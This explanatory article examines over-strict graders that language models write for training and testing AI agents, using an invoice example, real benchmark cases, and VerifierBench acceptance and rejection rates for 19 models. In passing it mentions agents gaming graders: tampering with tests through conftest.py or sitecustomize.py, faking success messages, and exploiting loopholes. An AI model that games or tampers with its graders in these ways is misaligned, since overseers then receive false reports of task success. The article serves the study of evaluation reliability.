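# Over-strict graders written by language models: how they reject correct solutions and what training on them does

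## What a grader is and how it can reject correct work

Developers train AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and operate other software, partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Success is usually decided by a grader, a program that inspects an attempt and returns pass or fail. Researchers also call it a verifier, a checker or a test suite. Graders sometimes pass incorrect work, for instance because an agent found a loophole. They can also fail correct work because they contain a condition that nobody set for the task. A grader with at least one such condition is over-strict. Over-strict graders matter more now that developers have language models write graders by the thousand.

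### The parts of a training task

Harbor's *Overview* documents a file format that several task-building projects share. In this format, a task is a folder that holds an instruction for the agent to read, an environment, and a test script, which is the grader. The environment is typically a container, an isolated piece of software that behaves like a small separate computer and has the files and programs the task needs. The test script writes a number to a file, usually 1 for pass and 0 for fail, and that number is the reward. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains that during training, the software runs the grader once after each attempt and reads the number.

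The folder can also hold a reference solution, a worked solution, hidden from the agent, that shows the task can be done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, recommends writing one for each task, on the grounds that a reference solution that passes proves the task solvable and confirms that the grader works. A pass is weaker evidence about the grader than this suggests, because a grader can pass the reference solution and still fail nearly every other correct one.

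An invented task makes this concrete. The instruction reads:

> The file /app/data/invoices.json lists all of the company's invoices. Save the overdue ones as a CSV file in the folder /app/output, with the columns invoice, customer and amount, in that order. An invoice is overdue if it is unpaid and its due date is before 1 March 2026.

A CSV file is plain text with one row per line and commas between the columns. The environment contains the invoice data, and somebody has to write the grader.

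### Why language models write the graders

People can write the graders for a test of agents by hand. Terminal-Bench, the standard benchmark for agents that work through a command line, has 89 tasks that humans made and checked (Pi, Lam and colleagues, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Training needs far more tasks. *Endless Terminals* (2026) argues that the cost of human annotation limits the size and variety of hand-made sets, and *Terminal-World* (2026) calls making this training data by hand prohibitively expensive, because the instruction, the environment and the example attempts all have to fit together.

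So the builders automate the writing of tasks and graders. *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares six pipelines that each produced between 1,600 and 264,200 tasks; the paper's own pipeline produced about 15,000. Model developers also do this in-house. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes agents that build thousands of terminal tasks, including the test scripts, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an agent that writes the container definition and the test script for tasks drawn from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI used coding models to generate 603 graders for office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos.

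The model that writes a grader can often see a reference solution. Pi and colleagues' pipeline doesn't write reference solutions, but if the source material includes one, the prompt tells the model to treat it as ground truth when designing the tests. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one agent write the reference solution and another write the grader afterwards. They warn that tests written after the solution easily overfit to it and reject other valid solutions.

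### Three correct submissions that fail

Suppose the reference solution for the invoice task saves its file as `overdue_invoices.csv`, lists the oldest debt first and writes amounts with two decimals. A model that has seen this output could easily write the following grader:

```python
import csv

def test_overdue_invoices():
    with open("/app/output/overdue_invoices.csv") as f:
        rows = list(csv.reader(f))
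    assert rows == [
        ["invoice", "customer", "amount"],
        ["1042", "Harlow Ltd", "1250.00"],
        ["1017", "Brandt and Co", "80.50"],
        ["1063", "Osei Foods", "312.00"],
    ]
```

The `assert` line fails the attempt unless the table in the file is identical to the table in the code. The reference solution passes. Now three agents hand in their work:

- One saves exactly the same table as `overdue.csv`. The grader finds no file under the name it looks for, and the attempt fails.
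- Another uses the expected file name but sorts by invoice number, so that 1017 comes before 1042. The comparison is sensitive to order, and the attempt fails.
- A third matches the name and the order but writes `1250.0` and `80.5`, as much data software does by default. The grader compares text with text, and the attempt fails.

All three agents did what the instruction required. Real cases are similar. Anthropic's guide mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench that found tests that required a script to be at a particular path, though the task hadn't specified one. The guide also mentions a grader in another benchmark that failed the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991….

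The standard vocabulary for such errors comes from statistics, with "positive" standing for a valid solution:

| | Grader returns pass | Grader returns fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution is valid** | Correct verdict: the reference solution's file | False negative: the same table under the name `overdue.csv` |
| **Solution is invalid** | False positive: a list with wrong amounts, if the grader only checked that a file exists | Correct verdict: a list that leaves out invoice 1063 |

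A grader's acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of valid solutions that it passes. Papers usually call it the true positive rate. The invoice grader was tested on four valid files, including the reference solution, and passed one, so *a* = 1/4. The rate depends on which valid solutions were tested. It also means little without the share of invalid solutions the grader passes, since a grader that passes everything has an acceptance rate of 100%.

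Unjustified conditions also compound, because a submission has to satisfy all of them. If correct submissions matched the expected name, order and number format half the time each, independently, only one in eight would pass, even though none of the three conditions looks that severe when read alone.

### Why accepting is harder than solving

An agent attempting the invoice task needs to produce only one acceptable file, but the grader has to recognise every acceptable file, including those its author didn't anticipate, and still reject the rest. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this asymmetry between solvers and graders.

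Even the toy example has many right answers. Its three rows can appear in six orders, and the amounts can be written as 1250.00, 1250.0 or 1250. That gives eighteen correct tables, and the agent may save any of them under any file name, but the grader above passes only one combination of table and name. With forty overdue invoices, the number of possible row orders alone would have 48 digits.

Because nobody can list all the valid solutions, the author of a grader has to work out which properties make a solution valid and test only those. In this example, the grader should test only that the file contains the right invoices and customers, and that the amounts are equal as numbers. The reference solution is a poor guide to these properties because it also has a particular file name, order and number format, and nothing in it shows which features the task required and which its author chose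 out of habit. Models evidently find this distinction hard to make, since all 19 that Yin and colleagues compared wrote graders that rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones.

### When a strict check is legitimate

A strict grader isn't necessarily over-strict. The invoice grader also requires the header row "invoice, customer, amount", in that order, and this is justified because the instruction specifies those columns. To test a grader for over-strictness, one can check whether the instruction, the tool documentation or an environment rule requires each of its conditions. Yin and colleagues call a condition an unjustified check when none of these requires it and it rejects solutions that they permit. A condition that nothing requires can still be harmless. For example, the instruction doesn't require the output file to be larger than zero bytes, but no correct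 submission could fail that check.

The file name, the row order and the number format all fail the test. A repaired grader would open whatever CSV file it finds in the folder, sort the rows before comparing them and convert the amounts to numbers. It would still compare the amounts, because dropping that comparison would let wrong sums through, replacing a false negative with a false positive.

The instruction alone doesn't show whether a grader is too strict, though, because the environment's files and tool documentation can add requirements. If `/app/data` contained a note that the company's exports always list the oldest debt first, row order would be a requirement, and the agent that sorted by invoice number would have made a real mistake by not looking. Similarly, if the task was to prepare a file for a supplied import program, and the program's manual specified that amounts must have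 two decimals, `80.5` would be wrong. Such set-ups are common by design. Pan and colleagues prompt their task-writing model to keep the instruction short and put the complexity into the environment's files, where the agent should find it by exploring.

The other way to repair the invoice task is to change the instruction instead of the grader. Peng and colleagues do this systematically. Before the rest of a task is built, an agent rewrites the raw task description to give every input and output file a full path and to fix output formats down to details such as CSV columns and numeric precision. If the invoice instruction had been rewritten this way, `overdue.csv` and `80.5` might well be errors. The agent that sorted by invoice number would still be right, unless the rewritten text also fixed an order. The drawback is that the tasks look less like requests from actual people, who rarely specify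 decimals. Pan and colleagues deliberately vary the style of their instructions, including requests of only one to three sentences. The less an instruction specifies, the more variation its grader has to tolerate.

Some cases remain arguable. An accountant might accept "1,250.00 EUR" as an amount, while a programmer who has to feed the file into another system might not. Anthropic's guide sensibly suggests that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict. If they would not, the problem is in the instruction, and no version of the grader will be fair to everyone.

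### From a verdict to a training signal

A false negative in a benchmark lowers the agent's score, but in training it changes the agent itself. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over the attempts it might make, and adjusts the policy so that rewarded attempts become more likely. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments, describes a popular family of methods that can be called group-relative training. The best known is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. In these methods, the model attempts the same task several times, each attempt is graded, and each reward is compared with the group's average. Attempts that did better than the average become more likely, and attempts that did worse become less likely. If all the attempts pass, or all of them fail,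 none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Under pass/fail reward, the model therefore learns only from an informative group, one with at least one pass and at least one fail.

If most attempts in a group list the right invoices but only one happens to use the file name, row order and decimals that the invoice grader requires, only that one passes. Training then makes its file name and row order more likely, as well as everything else in the attempt, and makes the other correct attempts less likely along with the wrong ones.

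Some developers instead use graders to filter training data. They have a strong model attempt the tasks, keep the attempts that pass, and train a smaller model to imitate them. The harm from an over-strict grader is harder to notice here. The grader discards correct attempts that differ from the reference solution.

The effect of an over-strict grader on training depends on whether it ever passes anything. An all-reject grader fails every solution it was tested on, valid or not. A small mistake could make the invoice grader reject every file. If its expected amounts were numbers rather than text, nothing would match, because the reader returns text and Python never treats the text "1250.00" as equal to the number 1250. Such a grader never produces an informative group, so the computing time spent on its tasks is wasted. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of graders with systematic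 errors, notes that if a grader fails every answer in some domain, training on that domain can at best plateau, since the model receives no useful signal there.

A partly accepting grader passes some valid solutions and fails others, as the original invoice grader does. It does produce informative groups, and it steers the model toward the solutions it happens to accept. In one experiment from the same study, the grader failed every answer in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

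All-reject graders are also easier to spot, since no attempt succeeds. Anthropic's guide says that when a strong model never passes a task in many trials, the task is more likely broken than hard. The report *K2-Horizon* (2026) also treats tasks that no agent solved in four tries as suspect, and says the leading cause of false alarms was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the grader. (In the invoice task, both might count an invoice due on 1 March itself as overdue.) Such a grader fails every correct answer but is not quite all-reject, because it passes the faulty reference solution and would pass any agent that repeated the error.

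A grader that accepts some correct solutions and rejects others is harder to detect, because its pass rate looks like that of a moderately difficult task. When Pan and colleagues ran a strong model on their synthetic tasks, 5,004 of 14,040 attempts (35.6%) passed, and they took the low pass rate as an indirect sign that the tasks were difficult. They may be right, but a grader that wrongly failed correct attempts would also lower the pass rate, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the pass rate alone.

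## Which checks reject correct solutions, as seen in grader code

A grader's code, unlike the pass rate, usually shows whether the grader is over-strict. In some published cases, language models wrote the code. Yin and colleagues picked model-written graders that had failed valid solutions and searched their code for unjustified checks. These models had seen only what a solver would see, without a reference solution, so copying from one can't explain their mistakes.

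Human programmers wrote the other graders. Several benchmarks and training sets use open-source software projects' own tests as graders. In SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, the agent reads a bug report (programmers call it an issue), edits the project's code, and passes if the tests pass. The agent never sees the tests, which come from the change that fixed the bug in the real project, so the programmers who wrote them already had one solution.

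### One exact output

The invoice grader compared text with text, and so failed amounts written as `80.5`. Some of the model-written graders that Yin and colleagues read make the same mistake with other values. One accepted currencies only in ISO format, another accepted device identifiers only if they were numeric, and another decoded only some of the ways in which TeX, a typesetting language, can write a space. The tasks permitted other forms of all three. In code, the conditions on currencies and devices could look like this (the lines are illustrations):

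```python
assert re.fullmatch(r"[A-Z]{3}", currency)   # fails "US dollars"
assert device_id.isdigit()                   # fails "TV-204"
```

Both lines look like harmless sanity checks, which is probably why a model would write them. A fairer grader would convert "US dollars" and "USD" to the same code before comparing them, and would look the device up in the environment's device list instead of checking the characters in its identifier.

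With the right tools, this kind of translation can go a long way. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) grades programs written in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. Two correct programs may print the same formula with its terms in a different order, or write `b*b` where the other has `b^2`. The grader therefore has FORM subtract one formula from the other and passes the program if the result is zero:

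```
Local Z = (ref) - (gen);
```

It also ignores any extra formulas the program prints. Even so, the paper calls the score a conservative lower bound on correctness. The reference solutions contain some arbitrary conventions, and the paper acknowledges that its own model may have learned them, since its training data came from the same family of pipelines.

An exact comparison can also fail because the grader computes the wrong expected value. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) uses a function that should return the sorted, unique elements that two lists, `l1` and `l2`, have in common. With the variable names shortened, one of the assertions in the study is:

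```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The assertion goes through `l1` element by element, keeps both copies of 1, and rejects the right answer because it doesn't equal [1, 1]. The study contrasts this with a correct assertion, which checks that every returned element is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no duplicates. That assertion never rejects a right answer, but it would be too weak as a grader because an empty list passes for any input. The exact comparison `ret == sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))` accepts only the right answer, which is appropriate here because the function's description allows only one output for each input.

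It can be hard to tell from the line alone whether an exact check is fair. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, had a model strengthen human-written tests that let wrong solutions through. One test contained the line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, presumably meant to check that the list had one entry. Python's test library treats the second argument as an error message, so any non-empty list passed. The model replaced the line with `assertEqual(acls, [('read', '/')])`. The new check catches wrong lists that the old one passed, but it would also fail a correct fix that returned an additional legitimate entry, if the issue allows one.

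### Fixed locations

The fix for a grader that accepts only one output path is the same as for the invoice grader. Some graders of code changes have a different problem with locations, because they restrict which files the agent may edit.

Yin and colleagues' clearest case is Django-11734, a task about a bug in the way Django, a web framework, builds certain database queries. The grader, which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote, rejected any patch that changed a file meeting this condition:

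```python
path.endswith(("conftest.py", "sitecustomize.py", "__init__.py"))
```

Two of these names make sense as a defence against cheating. Python loads `sitecustomize.py` when it starts, and the test runner pytest loads `conftest.py`, so an agent could use either to tamper with the tests. `__init__.py` also runs automatically when a program imports the package it belongs to, but it can contain ordinary source code. Django's `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py` contains such code, and the task didn't forbid editing it. All four valid patches in the test set edited that file, and the grader failed all four before running any of them.

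The same model, working in a different harness (the software that runs a model as an agent), wrote a better grader for the same task. It made sure that the test files were unchanged, applied the patch, and then ran both a check of the bug itself and Django's existing query tests. In outline:

```python
if any(path in protected_test_files for path in changed_files):
    return "FAIL"
return run_behaviour_tests(patch)
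```

This grader passed all four valid patches. Both graders rejected all ten invalid ones, so the ban on `__init__.py` caught nothing extra in these test cases.

Two graders for Matplotlib-14623, a task on a plotting library, restricted which directories a patch could edit. One left `lib/mpl_toolkits/` out of its list of permitted directories. The other protected every Python file in `lib` outside `lib/matplotlib/`. Both graders failed all four valid patches because the patches edited `lib/mpl_toolkits/mplot3d/axes3d.py`, which holds the library's code for three-dimensional axes. The outline above would also accept these patches if they worked. Some graders by GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, went further and required the patch to contain particular code or text, or to make the repair in a particular place, again before testing whether the fix worked.

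### One order of rows, calls or steps

When the rows of a table may come in any order, the repair is a one-line change:

```python
assert rows == expected                    # accepts one order
assert sorted(rows) == sorted(expected)    # accepts any order
```

Comparing the two tables as sets would also ignore order, but sets drop duplicates, so a submission that listed one invoice twice would pass.

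Tasks that accept output in any order are common enough that graders need a standard way to handle them. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which builds graders for algorithmic programming problems, has a model write a special comparison function wherever a plain comparison with the reference output won't work. This was necessary for 25.4% of the problems, a figure that also includes problems with other kinds of freedom, such as those that accept any sequence of operations with the right effect. *LongReasonArena* (2025), a benchmark of long reasoning, has a model first label each problem as order-dependent or order-independent and then write a comparison to match.

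Two labels aren't always enough, though. Suppose the invoice instruction had specified the oldest debt first, and two invoices were due on the same day. The order would matter, except between those two. A strict comparison would fail half the correct tables and an order-blind one would pass unsorted tables. The grader has to test the required property directly:

```python
assert sorted(rows) == sorted(expected)
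assert due_dates == sorted(due_dates)
```

The same problem arises with the steps an agent takes. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a tool for testing agents written in Java, in which a test case can list the tools that the agent should call. In strict mode the rule is, in effect:

```python
if actual_calls != expected_calls:
    return "FAIL"
```

Suppose the expected calls are `look_up_customer`, `look_up_invoice` and `send_reminder`, in that order. An agent fails if it looks up the invoice before the customer, although neither lookup depends on the other, or if it makes one extra lookup. The tool's relaxed mode allows extra calls but still requires the expected ones in order, so swapping the lookups still fails. The paper acknowledges that the tool doesn't check which calls depend on the results of others. This example follows from the tool's rule and isn't a recorded false rejection. How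 often the rule rejects correct runs depends on the sequences developers enter. Some tasks do require a fixed order, such as when a bank must verify a customer's identity before disclosing a balance.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark set in environments that change while the agent works, has a more tolerant grader. It lets the agent make any number of read-only calls in any order. It compares only the calls that change something with those in a minimal reference run, and enforces an order only where one action depends on another. It matches identifiers exactly, while a language model judges free text. On 450 labelled runs, the grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time, which leaves about nine errors of any kind. The grader still requires the same number of state-changing calls to each tool as in the reference run. If the reference sends two people separate messages and the tool allows several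 recipients, an agent that sends one message to both would presumably fail.

### Implementation details

Apart from the repair locations, the cases so far concern what the agent produces or does. Other graders check how the solution works internally, and the best-documented examples come from human-written tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the case of pylint-4551. Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, ignored type hints, the notes in the code that say what type of value a variable should have. The person who reported this wanted to see something like `a : String` in the diagram. The programmer who fixed it happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name:

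```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. An agent that solves the problem with a helper called `read_type_hint`, or with no new helper at all, triggers an import error, and then none of the tests in the file can run. A fair test would run pyreverse on a small example class and look at the diagram:

```python
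diagram = run_pyreverse(example_class)
assert re.search(r"\ba\s*:\s*(str|String)", diagram)
```

Liu and colleagues found a similar case in walinuxagent-951. The program's help text left out an option called `-show-configuration`, and the only test that decides the reward is:

```python
message = usage()
assert "-show-configuration" in message
```

Before the fix, the function `usage()` printed the help text and returned nothing. The programmer who fixed the bug also made it return the text, and the test depends on that. An agent that simply adds the missing option to the printed text has done everything the issue requires, but `usage()` still returns nothing, and Python can't search nothing for a string. The test needs to look at what a user would see:

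```python
result = subprocess.run(["waagent", "-help"], capture_output=True, text=True)
assert "-show-configuration" in result.stdout + result.stderr
```

(The last line searches both streams that a program can print to, because picking one of them would introduce another unjustified check.)

The evidence for walinuxagent is unusually direct because it comes from scoring a working patch rather than from an opinion of the test. A language model, acting as an auditor, wrote a patch that fixed the bug differently from the original programmer, confirmed that the help text then showed the option, and ran the patch through the same scorer that computes the reward in training. The reward was 0. Liu and colleagues rely on the auditor's record and did not repeat the run.

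Requiring a specific name can also make a test measure memory instead of skill. The tests for django-14725 use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it did so by recalling that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Changing the test is less obviously the right fix here, because a test can't use a new parameter without naming it. The task description should therefore state the name.

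Model-written graders also contain such conditions, and some are hard to judge. For Django-12155, four graders by GPT-6 Astra required an old internal helper, `trim_docstring`, to remain available, so they failed the valid patches, which had replaced it with a function from Python's standard library. Yin and colleagues didn't count this as an unjustified check, because other code might still rely on the helper and the task materials didn't settle the matter. They also didn't count a grader for a task about sending a movie recommendation, which rejected any solution code containing an import statement, a class definition or a `with` block. One valid solution began with two imports, but the instructions to the grader's author hadn't fully specified the form of the solution code.

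### Incomplete lists

A grader that works from a list of permitted things rejects whatever its author forgot. In a banking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the agent has to submit a credit card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader with a list of permitted tools, meant to catch agents that made unrelated changes to the customer's data. In paraphrase:

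```python
ALLOWED = {...}       # lacks get_user_dispute_history_7291
if call.name not in ALLOWED:
    return "FAIL"     # "Unrelated or unsupported mutation."
```

The missing tool only reads the customer's dispute history. It was in the public list of tools, so the task clearly permitted it. All nine valid runs in the test set used it, and the grader failed all nine. A grader for a neighbouring task omitted the same tool and failed another nine.

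Three more banking graders together failed 27 valid runs because they did not accept tool calls made by the simulated customer. In τ²-bench, the customer can also use certain tools once the agent has authorised it. One grader accepted calls only from the agent, another explicitly rejected the format of the customer's calls, and the third had no code to handle them.

Gaia2's distinction between reading and changing solves the dispute-history problem:

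```python
if call.name in WRITE_TOOLS and call not in permitted_writes:
    return "FAIL"
```

`WRITE_TOOLS` is also a list, and if its author forgets a tool that changes data, an agent can misuse that tool and still pass. Building the list from the tool definitions is safer than typing it from memory, and comparing the final state of the database with the expected state is safer still.

The omission can also be a single word. In a τ²-bench shopping task, a customer wants to remove three office items from an order and keep the hiking items. If the shop can't cancel part of an order, the agent should change the delivery address instead. To find the right order, one of GPT-6 Astra's graders counted office items with a list of keywords, roughly like this:

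```python
OFFICE = ("laptop", "computer", "monitor", "keyboard", "chair", "headset")
office_items = [item for item in order
                if any(word in item.lower() for word in OFFICE)]
assert len(office_items) == 3
```

The order contained a mechanical keyboard, headphones, an office chair, a cycling helmet and hiking boots. The grader's list of office items included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two office items, rejected the order as the wrong one, and failed all nine valid runs. Headphones are the only candidate for the third office item in this order, though whether they are office equipment is debatable. Two other graders had the same omission.

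A longer list of words would only postpone the problem until somebody orders a desk lamp. The grader's author could have looked up the order in the environment once and then tested the outcome:

```python
assert orders[ORDER_ID].address == REQUESTED_ADDRESS
```

With this check, the grader doesn't have to classify any items.

### Assumptions about the input

Some graders fail a correct solution because it reaches them in a form they can't read. Yin and colleagues describe a task in which the agent cancels five restaurant reservations. The grader receives the agent's calls twice, once as structured data and once as the raw text that the agent wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, wrote a grader that checked the structured data correctly and then added:

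```python
raw_value = json.loads(raw)
```

JSON is a common text format for data, and this line fails on anything else. Nothing in the task description says that the raw text will be JSON. In the valid solutions it looked like Python code, beginning with `[RestaurantReservation_cancelBooking(bookingId='R123', ...`, and the grader failed all seven. In a different harness, the same model wrote a grader that used the structured data whenever it could read it and turned to the raw text only otherwise:

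```python
calls = parsed if parsed is not None else read_calls(raw)
```

That grader passed all seven valid solutions, and both graders rejected all twenty invalid ones.

Simply removing the parsing step doesn't always work so well. In another task, the agent had to change the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's grader rejected all six valid solutions because it couldn't read the profile as structured data. A grader by Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, accepted all six but barely checked whether the name and email were unchanged, and it accepted 12 of 18 invalid solutions. A grader by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did check those fields, and it accepted all six valid solutions and only 2 of the 18 invalid ones.

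Other graders assume that the agent will spell out a value that it may leave out. In a task about comparing DNA sequences, the tool has an optional argument for the type of mutation, with "insertion" as the default. The grader, by Alibaba's model Qwen3.7 Plus, reads each argument like this:

```python
actual_val = actual_args.get(key, "")
```

When the agent omits the argument, the grader puts an empty string in its place, compares that with "insertion" and fails the call. An agent that relied on the documented default was right to do so. Filling in the default before the comparison solves the problem:

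```python
actual_val = actual_args.get(key, DEFAULTS.get(key))
```

Most of the model-written graders described here failed every valid solution, but this one passed five of nine, depending on whether the agent had written out the default. It was also too lenient, because it passed a submission that made all the expected calls plus an unnecessary one with the same tool.

A grader that requires the database to change will reject a correct run in which no change was needed. If the delivery address that a customer requests is already on file, a competent agent changes nothing, and `assert before != after` fails it. The grader should test `after.address == requested_address` instead. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had a model write graders that compare the database before and after each run. They argue that such code is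 fragile on its own because it works only if the database always shows whether the agent succeeded. In their synthetic environments it sometimes didn't, because of timeouts and incomplete updates.

### Behaviour that nobody requested

In the last group of cases, the test is a reasonable one for a task that the agent didn't get. OpenAI's example is sympy-18199, from a library for symbolic mathematics. The function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the real project, however, one change fixed this problem and two others, and its summary says that the function now also supports composite moduli, that is, values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three problems. In OpenAI's runs,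 models often fixed the reported problem correctly and failed on the rest. A grader for the task as described needs only a check such as this one, along with the existing tests that guard against new bugs:

```python
assert 0 in nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17, all_roots=True)
```

Liu and colleagues found a milder case in cookiecutter-964. Cookiecutter creates project folders from templates, which can include small scripts called hooks. According to the issue, Cookiecutter deletes files that already existed if a hook fails. Two of the three tests that decide the reward also require the files to survive a different failure, which occurs when the template uses an undefined variable. A patch that fixes only the reported failure passes one of the three tests and earns no reward.

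In this case Liu and colleagues kept the tests and rewrote the issue to cover any failure after the tool has started on the folder. They reasoned that the issue was at fault because the additional requirement is legitimate behaviour that a user would notice. They discarded the walinuxagent task instead, because telling the agent to make `usage()` return a string would have turned a request to fix a bug into a request to reproduce one programmer's solution. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how to repair the sympy task. Adding the two missing problems to the description would make the task harder, and removing their tests would make it easier.

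### Selected cases and frequency

Yin and colleagues attributed the failures of 16 graders, all by GPT-6 Astra, to unjustified checks:

| Unjustified check | Tasks | Graders | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects source files that the agent may edit | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Accepts only some permitted forms of a value | 3 | 5 | 35 |
| Rejects tool calls that the customer may make | 3 | 3 | 27 |
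| Omits a permitted read-only tool | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Omits a word from a category list | 2 | 3 | 27 |
| **Total** | **12** | **16** | **119** |

We can't tell from these numbers which mistakes are common, because Yin and colleagues chose graders that had failed valid solutions and could help explain why. The last column depends heavily on how many versions of each solution the test set contained. For example, all 27 rejections in the row on category lists come from the missing word "headphones", in two tasks built around the same order. Yin and colleagues identified the causes by reading the code and didn't rerun the graders without the suspicious condition, so a solution rejected by one condition might also have failed another.

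The human-written cases are no more representative. Liu and colleagues say they picked theirs as brief illustrations, and OpenAI drew its examples from problems that its models had trouble solving or had solved suspiciously well. The model-written and human-written cases come from different tasks and were selected differently, so they don't establish that models forget items on lists while humans test for the internals of their own solutions. That difference may exist, since a programmer who has just written `get_annotation` will naturally import it, but the graders for Django-12155 show that models test for internals too.

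## Benchmark tests of how often models write over-strict graders

Measuring how often models write over-strict graders requires graders that were not selected for their faults and solutions known to be valid. Yin and colleagues' benchmark, VerifierBench, has both. For each of 222 tasks, a model writes one grader, which then judges a set of solutions the model never saw. The sets total 4,993 test cases, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid.

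The benchmark counts false negatives, which are valid solutions that a grader rejects. A grader can reject a valid solution because it applies an unjustified check, or because its own code breaks and it catches the error and returns "fail". Distinguishing these cases requires reading the code, so the rates below include wrong rejections from any cause.

### How the benchmark works

The tasks come from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95 of them, the grader must check which tools the agent called and with which arguments. In another 80, the state tasks, it must check how the agent interacted with its environment or what it left behind, such as a changed order in a shop's database. The remaining 47 are bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench.

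The model that writes the grader gets the same instruction and environment as a solver would, plus a description of the form solutions will take. It has 90 minutes per task and may test its draft on solutions it writes itself. It doesn't see the reference solution, the original benchmark's grader or the test cases.

An average task has seven valid test cases: the reference solution, about four cosmetic variants that change the formatting or some other detail that doesn't matter, and about two real alternatives that use a different implementation or reach the result by a different path. Of the invalid cases, 2,629 are ordinary mistakes, such as omitting a required step or getting one important value wrong, and 798 are attempts to trick the grader, for instance by faking a success message.

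All this depends on the labels being right, so Yin and colleagues put the test cases and the original graders through six checks:

1. They ran the original grader on every test case and compared its verdict with the label they had assigned when they made the case.
2. They ran it again from the same starting state to see whether the verdict changed.
3. They traced each verdict to the exact version of the test case and grader that produced it.
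4. They looked for cases within a task that give the grader identical information but carry opposite labels.
5. They made sure that the test cases expose three useless graders: one that passes everything, one that fails everything and one that passes only the reference solution.
6. They damaged the original graders in 1,410 ways, for example by removing a check, and confirmed that some test case got a different verdict each time.

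The fifth check matters most for over-strictness because it guarantees that every task has at least one valid variant that doesn't match a copy of the reference solution.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. It removed 35 of those 37 because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passed. VerifierBench therefore has no tasks from the benchmark most like the invoice example. The audit also left only tasks in which every label agrees with the original grader, so the valid cases can't include a valid solution that the original grader wrongly fails. If the original graders are too strict in places, the benchmark tests a narrower range of valid solutions than the tasks permit.

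The score adds two rates, each averaged over tasks:

> score = acceptance rate + rejection rate − 100

Here the rejection rate is the percentage of invalid solutions that the grader fails. A perfect grader scores 100. A grader that fails everything has an acceptance rate of 0 and a rejection rate of 100, so it scores 0, as does a grader that passes everything. A model can score below zero because a crash or timeout earns no credit toward either rate.

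### Acceptance and rejection rates

Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in the same harness, called Pi. Acceptance ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and rejection from 79.2% to 96.3%. Every model had the higher rate for rejection. Averaged over the models, the graders accepted 52.4% of valid solutions and rejected 86.6% of invalid ones. The table gives a selection, with acceptance also broken down by type of task (all figures except the score are percentages):

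| Model | Score | Invalid rejected | Valid accepted | Tool calls | State | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 94.6 | 67.4 | 92.8 | 31.0 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 86.3 | 67.7 | 92.1 | 41.2 | 63.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 83.2 | 70.2 | 92.2 | 38.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 96.0 | 56.8 | 86.5 | 23.0 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.8 | 79.2 | 65.5 | 88.3 | 33.8 | 73.6 |
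| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.2 | 82.6 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 49.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.2 | 87.1 | 35.2 | 73.9 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 10.6 | 89.5 | 21.1 | 42.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| **Mean of all 19 models** | 39.0 | 86.6 | 52.4 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 40.2 |

Acceptance of valid solutions varies greatly with the type of task, while rejection of invalid ones varies little, with means of 85.8%, 85.2% and 90.6% for the three types. On tool calls, eight of the 19 models accepted valid solutions more reliably than they rejected invalid ones. On state tasks, every model accepted fewer than half of the valid solutions. A plausible reason is that a grader can compare a list of tool calls directly with the instruction, while a state grader often has to replay the agent's actions and inspect the result, which leaves more room for error. But the three groups also come from different source benchmarks, and GPT-6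 Astra's acceptance rate varied widely between sources even within the state tasks, so the type of task may not be the cause.

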